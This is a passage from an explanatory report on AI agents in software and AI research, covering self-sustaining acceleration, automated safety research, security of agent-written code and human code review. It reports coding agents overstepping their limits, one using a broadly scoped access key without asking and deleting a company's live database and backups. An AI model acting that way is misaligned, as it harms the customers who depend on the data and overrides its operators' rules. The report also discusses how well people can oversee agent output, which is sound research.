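Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Newer models have come out since, and the team plans to test some of them. The most serious doubt about what this means for the labs, which Kirgis and colleagues raise themselves, is that nobody outside them knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If that development mostly consists of improving well-defined scores, as Anthropic suggests when it describes progress as incremental, agents could speed it up a great deal even if they can't write a decent paper.

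Across about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own automated reviewer never accepted the work, and it found many of the same faults as the human experts. A reviewer that can tell good research from bad could help agents improve by supplying the rewards for reinforcement learning, much as hidden tests do for code. But both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment doesn't show whether this reviewer can recognize good research or would reject everything.

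### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, show why a machine able to design better machines might not set off an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. Better algorithms make a model more capable, and a more capable model helps find better algorithms, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI could keep it going without any more people or chips. That happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1.

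1. The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability, has roughly tripled each year. The staff and chips devoted to research have also roughly tripled, so the return is about 1.
2. The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5. A model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, each time efficiency grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7.
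3. The effect of capability on research is the extra research effort that each additional point is worth. Nobody has measured this properly.

For the product to exceed 1, the third number has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point has to make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to increase Anthropic's research productivity by about 15 percent.

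The economists estimate the real number roughly by starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code and there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineering at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If uplift rose from 1 to 4 over those 16 points, each point increased it by about 9 percent (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At 15 percent a point, uplift would now be more than 9. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

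Even the 9 percent is probably too high, since it relies on the staff survey being accurate and leaves out the part of research that depends on chips. But it is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful toward the end. If uplift had gone from 2 to 4 over the last five points, each of those points would have added about 15 percent, which is the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. The economists use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, but they also cite a newer estimate of tenfold that covers all the methods that go into a model. With tenfold growth and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent a point, below the 9 percent. Growth in research effort may also be underestimated, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July that the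 share of its research computing power spent on running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. I wouldn't put much weight on whether the calculation comes out above or below the threshold.

A self-sustaining acceleration could also be brief. Agents are especially good at making code run faster, but if a program already gets half of the possible speed out of a chip, no improvement can more than double its speed. Gains are also limited when training has two parts and AI improves only one. If each part uses half the computing power and one becomes ten times more efficient, the total computing power needed falls to 55 percent of what it was, and further improvements to that part can never bring it below 50 percent. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to the chips instead of the researchers. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI learned to improve the other part.

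Progress could also be narrow, with models improving quickly at software, mathematics and other work that a program can check, but slowly at everything else. Such models might still find a method, such as a way to learn from far less data, that makes progress broader.

More capable models earn more revenue, which buys more chips, creating another feedback loop that doesn't depend on better algorithms. This already happens within individual companies and could relieve the shortage of computing power, as long as companies can build the data centers. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

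### Less time for safety, and faster safety research

If research does accelerate, people will have less time to find problems in one model before the next arrives. How much safety work they can do in that time depends on how much that work speeds up too. Suppose agents make 80 percent of the work of improving models ten times faster, but only 40 percent of safety work, because more of the safety work calls for judgment. By Amdahl's law, new models arrive 3.57 times as often, while safety researchers work 1.56 times as fast. They can then do only 44 percent as much work on each model as before. Nobody has measured these shares, and the real ones may be more favorable. But some safety work can't go faster at all, such as waiting to see what goes wrong when millions of people use a model for several months.

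Automating safety research would help close that gap. The best evidence so far that it might work is an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026. Agents running on Claude had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one, which resembles the problem people will face if AI becomes more capable than they are. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another.

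Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap it recovered between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If those were 60 and 90 percent, a method that reached 75 percent would have recovered half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined working time, at a computing cost of about $18,000, or $22.50 per hour worked.

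The result is striking, but the method didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells. People also chose the problem and decided how to score it, and scoring was possible only because the researchers already had the correct answers. People supervising a model that knows more than they do won't have those answers, so they won't be able to tell whether a method has recovered 97 percent of the gap or 20 percent.

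The experiment shows that agents can make fast progress on a safety problem once someone has defined a numerical score for it. Many safety problems have no such score. The question about personas that the agent failed on in the NeurIPS experiment, which came partly from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, is much more open-ended. Encouragingly, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in that experiment. The agents gave up attractive claims when their results didn't support them, so their work was poor but apparently honest. Agents doing safety research would need both honesty and good judgment, especially if they were studying their own successors.

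Safety research would also need a fair share of the computing power. In a sample week in July, safety received about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the portion used for AI-driven work. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company also points out that safety research can take people a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training a frontier model.

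## How reliable and secure is code written by agents?

Coding agents make ordinary mistakes, such as failing to handle empty accounts or leaving out a security check. Many studies examine only AI-written code, so it is harder to tell whether agents make more of these mistakes than people do. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that security benchmarks typically have no matched human baseline. For instance, *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45 percent of AI-written samples failed security checks, and an analysis of GitHub files attributed to AI in which 12.1 percent of the Python files had a detectable weakness. These figures are a good reason to check the code, but people might have done no better on the same programs.

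### Faults after the merge

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares 33,596 GitHub pull requests from five commercial agents with 4,027 from people, all from between December 2024 and July 2025. It measures how often developers reverted (undid) merged changes within 90 days. They reverted 11.5 percent of people's merged changes, 6.1 percent of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5 percent of those by Devin, another agent. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were between 10.5 and 12.5 percent, too close to the human rate to tell apart.

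Codex's low rate may partly reflect where people used it. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, found that one project supplied 8,913 of these agent pull requests, more than a quarter of the total. Kraishan's human changes come from 810 projects, which supplied only 9,750 of the agents' changes, so much of the comparison is between different projects. People also choose which tasks to give an agent. Kraishan identified reversals from the messages attached to later changes to the same file, which misses rewrites that the messages don't mention and may count reversals of other work. Still, Kraishan's study is evidence that agents' code isn't generally reversed soon after it is merged, at least in popular public projects.

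Evidence about live services is weaker. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* describes a survey by New Relic. Technology leaders rated AI-written code above their own engineers' code when it was submitted, but New Relic says the AI-written code caused close to twice as many critical problems in use as human code that colleagues had reviewed. New Relic sells tools for monitoring live software, so it has an obvious interest in this result. Most teams also said they often release AI-written code without checking it line by line, so the difference in review could explain the extra problems even if the agents wrote equally good code.

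### Security weaknesses

Studies comparing agents' code with people's have produced conflicting results on security. Kraishan searched the added code for risky patterns, such as a password written directly into the program, and found at least one in 2.9 percent of the agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of people's. Claude Code had the highest rate, 9.5 percent, but its pull requests were much longer, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 for people.

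Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, found the opposite in newer data. They collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who agreed to share them, about 69 percent of them with Claude Code. They ran Semgrep, a program that scans code for weaknesses, on the files before and after each commit. Commits introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 lines where an agent wrote more than 99 percent of the code, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all of it and 0.15 where people and an agent both wrote code.

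This nearly fourfold gap may exaggerate the difference between agent-written and human-written code. The rate across all commits was 0.13, so sessions in which the agent wrote almost all the code can have supplied no more than about 6 percent of the lines, although they made up 41 percent of sessions. Most of the other lines probably came from sessions in which people wrote all the code. If some of those lines were data files or copied libraries, they would make the human rate look lower than it is. The low rate for code that people and agents wrote together also suggests that much of the problem arises when nobody corrects what the agent writes.

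An agent can also copy a weakness from the code around it. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested this on five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026). They chose 20 places in real C and C++ projects that had once contained a known vulnerability, a flaw an attacker may be able to exploit.

1. They removed the code at that place and described what it should do.
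2. They prepared two copies of the project. In one, similar code elsewhere included the right safety check, such as making sure that data fits the space reserved for it. In the other, that code lacked the check.
3. An agent wrote the missing code five times in each copy.
4. They built the program and gave it an input known to trigger the original flaw.

The task was the same in both copies, so the surrounding code explains any consistent difference. With secure examples nearby, 91 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts built successfully and survived the input, compared with 42 percent with insecure examples. The average gap across the five models was 35.4 percentage points. Warning the agents not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Yet when the researchers asked agents to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the flaw about 70 percent of the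 time.

Sun and colleagues deliberately chose difficult places in the code. People also copy from neighboring code, but no programmers did the same tasks, so the study can't show whether agents do it more. The effect was much smaller in a second experiment, in which three models built 96 web applications beside unrelated ones. Insecure neighboring applications lowered the share of applications that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

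A simple calculation shows how copying could affect a codebase over time. Suppose each new piece of code imitates one existing piece at random, with GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates. If a share *s* of the existing code is secure, new code is secure with probability

0.91*s* + 0.42(1 − *s*)

This equals *s* when *s* is 0.42/0.51, or about 0.82. A codebase that started fully secure would drift down toward 82 percent secure, and one that started below that level would improve toward it. So flaws wouldn't spread without limit, and fixing one would also remove a bad example for later work.

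### How maintainers treat agents' security changes

Agents also propose changes meant to improve security. Siddiq and colleagues searched the same 33,596 agent pull requests for words such as "vulnerability" and "password" and found 2,598 candidates. Two researchers with security experience read the candidates and confirmed that 1,293 were related to security, or 3.85 percent of all the agents' pull requests. The largest groups added or extended security features (554) or fixed vulnerabilities (506). Smaller groups changed security settings or updated outside software the project relied on. Many of the security pull requests also restructured code or added tests and documentation.

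Maintainers, the people in charge of a project, accepted these changes less often than others:

| Pull requests | Share merged | Median time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, security | 61.5% | 3.9 hours |
| Agents, other | 77.3% | 7 minutes |
| People, security | 79.2% | 7.0 hours |
| People, other | 83.5% | 4.4 hours |

Agents' security changes drew more than twice as many comments as their other changes. Acceptance rates ranged from 49.6 percent for Copilot to 86.6 percent for Codex, with Devin at 52.1 percent, Claude Code at 58.6 percent and Cursor at 76.5 percent.

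Data from Siddiq and colleagues suggest that description length explains most of the lower acceptance, which they interpret as extra caution toward agents on security. They sorted pull requests into three groups by description length. Among short and medium ones, maintainers merged security changes about as often as others, roughly 85 percent of the time. Among long ones, they merged 53.4 percent of security changes and 60.2 percent of others. Three-quarters of the security changes were long, compared with 29 percent of the rest. If the agents' other pull requests had the same mix of lengths as the security ones, maintainers would have merged about 66 percent of them instead of 77. The gap between security and other changes would then be less than 5 points, close to the 4.3-point gap for pull requests written by people.

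Description length is an imperfect measure of size, though. The median description of a security pull request was 42 words for Codex and 421 for Claude Code, so sorting by length also partly sorts by agent. The researchers' most accurate model for predicting rejection from the title and description was right 71 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for always guessing "merged". Acceptance also doesn't prove that a fix is secure, since a maintainer can merge a faulty fix or reject a sound one that is too long to check.

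### Maintaining code over many changes

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures whether agents' early changes make later ones harder. In each of its 100 tasks, agents start with an old version of a real Python project and work toward a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits newer. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent studies the failing tests and writes a short list of requirements. A second agent changes the code, and the benchmark runs the tests again.

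After each round, the benchmark calculates how much of the gap the agents have closed. If 100 tests pass at the start and 120 pass in the later version, reaching 110 scores 0.5. Falling to 90 scores −0.1, because the agents have broken a tenth of what worked. The overall score is a weighted average of these results:

score = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

Here *aᵢ* is the result after round *i*, and a γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Suppose one pair of agents scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 over three rounds, and another scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Both average 0.5 when γ is 1. When γ is 2, the first pair gets about 0.46 and the second about 0.54, so the pair whose early work made later work easier scores higher.

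Chen and colleagues tested 20 models. Most got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed before, and only two models, both Claude Opus, did so in more than half. This is a strict standard, since an agent that breaks something in only 7 percent of rounds has about a 23 percent chance of getting through 20 rounds without breaking anything. The agents also weren't allowed to run the tests themselves, which they can normally do. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company, so these results from early 2026 probably understate what current agents can do. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a later release of the benchmark with 226 tasks.

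For the tasks that models solved, Chen and colleagues compared the models' code with the code the projects' developers had written. Fifteen of the 20 models followed style conventions better than the developers did, but all 20 scored worse on a maintainability index that penalizes complicated code. Formulas of this kind may not predict actual problems, however.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents have more difficulty building on agent-written code than on human code. They removed working code from real projects and had an agent rewrite it. They kept only rewrites that passed the existing tests, then gave an agent the same follow-up task on the rewritten code and on the original human code. They tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four benchmarks. Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12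 of the 16 comparisons. The average drop across all 16 was about 4 percentage points, and the largest was 13.1.

Standard measures of code complexity mostly failed to explain the drop. The best predictors were small differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors, which existing tests can easily miss. The models may also have seen the human code and the real solution to the follow-up task during training, which could have given the human code an unfair advantage. The models in the experiment are about a year old, and nobody tested how well people could build on the agents' code.

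### Accidents on live systems

An agent with access to a live service can do damage before anyone reviews its work. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working on a task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes. It ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it without asking, using an access key that was meant for a limited purpose but gave it broad control over PocketOS's systems at Railway, a cloud provider.

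The agent used the key to delete a storage volume that held live data. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that Railway's system required no confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume, so a single command erased the data and the backups in nine seconds. Customers lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for people who had come to collect their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The newest usable backup was three months old. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, spent hours with customers rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

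Crane later asked the agent what had happened, and it replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken its rules. The reply got a lot of attention, but a model's explanation after the fact isn't a reliable record of what caused its action. The access key and the backups matter more, because rules in a prompt can't block a command. A narrower key would have kept the agent out of the live system, and separate backups would have saved most of the data.

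A similar accident happened three months later with a newer model, Claude Opus 5. It destroyed a database after mistaking a live environment for a test one, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). The developer had given it unrestricted permissions, and backups saved only part of the data. Two accidents don't show how often agents delete databases by mistake, or whether they do so more often than engineers, who also make this mistake.

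### One model's habits in many codebases

Even if agents introduce fewer faults per line than people, they could introduce more in total. If a company merges eight times as much code with half as many faults per line, it adds four times as many faults.

Agents' mistakes may also be more alike than those of human programmers. Suppose that at 20 companies, a flaw in the export button lets one customer read another's accounts. If 20 programmers each made a different mistake, an attacker has to find each one separately, but if one model made the same mistake in all 20 buttons, an attacker who finds it once can look for it at other companies. Programmers share habits too, since they learn from the same books and copy the same examples, but a few models now write code for a great many companies.

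Invented package names are the clearest evidence that models share habits. A package is ready-made software that programmers install by name from a public registry. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register such a name and fill the package with malware. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models from four companies about 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the package names they mentioned didn't exist, about the same as for commercial models in 2024. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker could register one of them and reach users of several companies' products.

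So far, attackers have made little use of this. About 1 percent of the invented names were registered within six months, although at least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware. In the 2024 study that Churilov repeated, 81 percent of the invented names each came from only one of the 16 models tested. Churilov tested plain answers, not agents with tools. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can correct itself, but if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds with no sign of a problem.

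Shared habits also help defenders, because a common mistake is easier to address than many independent ones. Once someone discovers it, every company can search for it, and the model's developer can train the next model to avoid it.

### Finding and repairing vulnerabilities

The models that introduce vulnerabilities can also find and repair them, including old ones in code written by people. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, models found flaws faster than people could patch them. For each reported flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real, check that the repair doesn't break anything else, and release the repair. Users then have to install it. If models find 100 real flaws a week and maintainers can handle 60, the backlog grows by 40 a week.

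Agents can write the patches too, but maintainers merged only 54 percent of the vulnerability fixes in Siddiq and colleagues' study, the lowest rate of any type of security change. In Baumann and colleagues' data, commits written almost entirely by agents fixed 0.08 weaknesses per 1,000 lines, twice the human rate, but introduced almost six times as many as they fixed. Commits that people and agents wrote together also fixed 0.08 but introduced only 0.15. These commits came from everyday programming sessions, in which few people had asked the agent to look for flaws. A company that assigns agents to find and fix flaws could do much better, as long as it has enough people to check the repairs.

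## Can people still review the code?

Somebody has to check the code an agent writes, and on most teams the main check is still code review. Its most obvious purpose is to find defects, such as an emailed link that shows one customer's books to another. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, point out that review also spreads knowledge, helps newcomers learn the system and gives an organization some control over what goes into its software.

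Suppose a colleague reviews the repair to the export button. She learns how exports work, so the bookkeeping service no longer depends on one person's knowledge of them. If she notices that the change adds a second way of sending email, she can ask the author to use the existing one, which keeps the design coherent. Her approval also puts a second person on record as having judged the change fit to merge, so the author is not the only one responsible for it. Even if a tool found every defect, using it in place of her review would mean that no one else on the team learned how exports work or shared responsibility for the change.

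### More code than people can read

Suppose a team has ten engineers who each review code for one hour a day, at 300 lines an hour. Their combined capacity is 3,000 lines a day. If the team produces 1,000 lines a day and the engineers split the review evenly, each spends 20 minutes on it.

Now suppose agents raise the team's output to 8,000 lines a day, the same eightfold increase that Anthropic reported for its typical engineer. In their hour of review, the engineers can read 37.5 percent of it. Reading everything would take each of them 2 hours and 40 minutes, a third of the working day. To read it all within the hour, they would have to spend 4.5 seconds on each line instead of 12.

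Revisions add to the review time. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after an agent fixes a problem, they feel they have to review the whole change again, because the agent may have altered other code. If every change needed one revision and a full second reading, the 2 hours and 40 minutes would become 5 hours and 20 minutes.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company gave its engineers twelve months to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there, from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code and had many new codebases, so its gains are probably larger than most companies could expect.

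The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labeled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored. Some of the increase would have happened without AI. The researchers compared each developer before and after adopting AI, allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated that adopting AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.46. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

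The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The pull requests were also longer, so the number of lines per reviewer grew roughly 2.4 times.

Over the same period, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume shows what happened to the amount of reviewing:

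| | Of every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Of the 310 that replaced them by spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. AI reviewers covered 84 percent of pull requests by the end, up from about 19 percent. The decline in the share reviewed by humans wasn't specific to AI-authored code. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, AI-authored ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review.

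Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, 90% of the pull requests that received a human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That time rose to a peak of 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered only because more changes went through without a human comment.

Despite all this, merge rates stayed roughly flat, and the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. It's possible that the reviews people stopped doing had caught little, or that the AI reviewers caught the same faults. He and colleagues take the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they give several reasons not to read more into them:

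- A more lenient review process lets more changes through, so a steady merge rate doesn't show that the changes were good.
- The share of reverts can fall simply because the total number of pull requests grows faster. The number of reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.
- The company may have used AI more for safer changes.
- A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem. A second email system that nobody needed could sit in the code for years.

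The researchers also checked whether developers had to fix AI-authored changes soon after merging them. Developers opened more bug fixes in the week after such a merge, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same margin, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than with repairs in particular.

### What reviewers say they understand

The November 2026 survey that Kerner describes suggests that many other companies have the same problem. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed engineers and leaders, and 45 percent of those who answered named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Thirty-eight percent said review had slowed since they adopted AI, while 25 percent said it had sped up. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the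 survey, sells automated review and benefits if companies believe their reviewers can't cope.

In the same survey, 82 percent said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, a result that fits the sponsor's interests less well. But 58 percent said they understand the code's intent without understanding every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. A company can therefore truthfully report that people review nearly all its code even if few of the reviewers could explain it.

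Reviewers seem to be wary of AI-written code, but they may not check it more closely. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trust AI-authored pull requests less than human ones. They pay particular attention to the size of the change and the expertise of the person who prompted the agent. But they reported doing largely the same checks for both kinds of code.

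### How developers oversee agents

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did much of their oversight before the agent wrote anything. They broke the work into small tasks, argued with the agent about its plan, and listed files it must never delete. They rarely watched it work, and when they did, they mostly glanced at its log. One developer found that correcting an agent after it went off course didn't help, and would instead stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

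The code was harder to review because the developers hadn't written it. One spent a long time trying to understand a program just to change a font size. Developers took shortcuts, such as relying on tests, assuming that an agent had followed its plan, and skimming its summary of the changes. They trusted agents most in the areas they knew least about. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another was reassured when two different agents gave similar answers, although models can make the same mistakes.

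The developers were stricter when more was at stake. One let agents "run wild" on demonstrations, while another approved every line of serious work because colleagues would rely on that developer's knowledge of the code when making decisions. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the tasks were small. The shortcuts probably matter more when agents work for hours on a whole ticket.

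*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined the same 33,596 agent pull requests that Kraishan studied. About 61 percent had no review on the public record, 23 percent had reviews only from other agents, and 16 percent had some human participation in the review. Maintainers may have read many of the rest without leaving a comment.

The low human participation mostly reflects which projects the agents worked on. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers took part in 30.1 percent of the agents' pull requests and 30.8 percent of the people's. But about 26 percent of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2 percent on people's. A reviewer could give such an instruction with or without reading the code carefully.

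Newer data from public projects are more encouraging. In the projects that Agarwal and colleagues followed, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, roughly the same as for pull requests written by people. At He and colleagues' company, unreviewed changes became more common over a similar period. This may be because volunteers who run public projects can turn work away, while the company had a target to meet.

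The result also depends on whether the developer who started an agent counts as a reviewer of its code or as the author. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, that developer was the only person to examine 40.1 percent of agents' pull requests, while 21.5 percent of human pull requests were reviewed only by their own author. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's if the developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. The distinction may not matter much for finding defects, since the developer didn't write the code and can look at it fairly fresh, but it matters a lot for spreading knowledge and responsibility, because no second person has looked at the change.

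### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is the tendency to check an automated system less closely than its risks require because it has usually been right. Even people with plenty of time can become complacent. But according to older automation research cited by He and colleagues, over-reliance grows when people can't keep up with the system they supervise.

The best evidence of habituation in code review comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which tracks 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines. The agents' pull requests didn't get smaller. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient with everyone.

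*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, separates a reviewer's experience from the date of the review to test whether better models could also explain rising approval. Approval rose with experience for 65 percent of reviewers, while the date made almost no difference. That counts against better models as the main cause, although about a third of the reviewers didn't follow the pattern.

Approval may also be rising because reviewers have learned which tasks an agent does well, in which case they were right to spend less time on those. Approval rates and comments aren't enough to distinguish this from complacency. That would require measuring how many flaws reviewers missed, for example by planting some.

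Software can improve even if reviewers do become complacent, but their complacency does the most harm when an agent's past record is no longer a good guide to its next change. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes are seriously flawed and attentive reviewers catch 80 percent of them, so 20 flaws get through. The agents improve until only 20 changes are flawed, and the reviewers relax until they catch only 40 percent. Now 12 flaws get through, and customers are better off. But if a new model, an unfamiliar kind of task or an attacker brings the number of flawed changes back to 100, the relaxed reviewers will let 60 through, three times as many as the attentive reviewers did.

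### Losing the skill to review

A reviewer who has time and is suspicious of the code still needs to be able to read it and work out why it fails. Engineers have mostly learned this by writing and debugging programs themselves. Anthropic supported research on what happens when they learn with AI instead, partly because people will find it harder to supervise increasingly capable AI if their own skills weaken (DevClass, 2026).

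In the randomized trial that Anthropic published in early 2026, Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All of them used Python every week, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once.

1. Everyone did a 10-minute warm-up without AI.
2. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant that saw their code and would write the answer if asked.
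3. Everyone took a quiz without AI. It had 14 questions and concentrated on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, the skills the researchers thought most important for oversight.

The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz, while the other group averaged 67 percent. The gap was largest on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

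Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write all their code averaged 39 percent, and four who kept asking it to debug their code averaged 24 percent. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 percent. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who were already struggling may have relied on the AI most.

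The quiz also came right after the task, so the trial didn't test whether the gap lasts. On the other hand, the gap might be wider with an agent that writes, runs and repairs the code. The assistant in the trial was a chatbot in a side panel, and an agent would leave learners with fewer errors to solve. Anthropic suspects that the group without the assistant learned to debug by solving such errors.

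In a later experiment, the effect persisted beyond the first session. For *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote programs with or without AI. Immediately afterward, 48 percent of those who used AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85 percent of those who didn't. When asked again later, 41 percent of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4 percent of the others. But the students without AI spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

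Observational evidence is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that cohorts of learners practice differently in ways consistent with AI use, but it can't show that AI caused the differences.

Junior engineers also learn from their colleagues. In the interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), 12 of 13 accounts described junior developers no longer asking senior ones how to implement something or which library to use. They still asked about the project's conventions, business rules and architecture. Senior engineers may well prefer those questions, but without the others they lose a chance to notice what a junior colleague hasn't understood.

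Agarwal and colleagues draw on thousands of blog posts and online discussions by programmers to describe how these problems could reinforce one another. People with too much code to review read it less closely, so they learn less about the system and become worse at reviewing the next change. This is a hypothesis based on opinions, and nobody has measured the whole cycle. Most of the experimental evidence concerns people who are still learning, so it's unclear how quickly experienced engineers would lose the ability to review code.

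### Supervising as a manager does

Perhaps engineers don't need to read most of the code. The head of a large engineering department can be responsible for the department's code without reading all of it. They decide what to build, hire capable engineers, set standards, look at results and investigate when something seems wrong. On this view, reading every line is a habit from a time when code took more work to write, and an engineer who gives it up can supervise much more work and think harder about the design.

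Dhanorkar and colleagues see developers already moving toward this "developer-manager" role. One interviewee wanted people to take full responsibility for the tests and let agents regenerate everything else. If the tests captured exactly what the product should do, nobody would have to look at the code.

The comparison with managers shows what engineers would need to supervise this way. A good manager has sources of information besides the employee's own account, but a developer who assumes that the agent followed its plan, or who accepts tests that the same agent wrote, is relying on the agent alone. Independent tests help, but somebody has to decide what they should check, which requires knowing the customers and the system well. Whether AI reviewers or mathematical proofs can supply the missing evidence is a separate question.

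Managers also have to know which changes need human review. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that an engineer who owns the affected area should review any change to payments, permissions, database structures or interfaces shared between programs, no matter who wrote it. CodeRabbit releases most low-risk changes without human review, but takes that option away from engineers who misjudge the risk.

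Choosing carefully which code to review can make up for much of the lost capacity. Suppose that 80 percent of the serious flaws in the 8,000 lines are in the 1,600 that handle payments, permissions and customer data. The ten engineers could read all 1,600 in 32 minutes each per day, while a full hour each on randomly chosen code would cover only 37.5 percent of the flaws. But this works only if they can tell which lines are risky. A change that seems only to reword an email could alter the link inside it and expose a customer's books. In the LeadDev survey, 68 percent said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, and only 18 percent said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far the damage from a change could spread.

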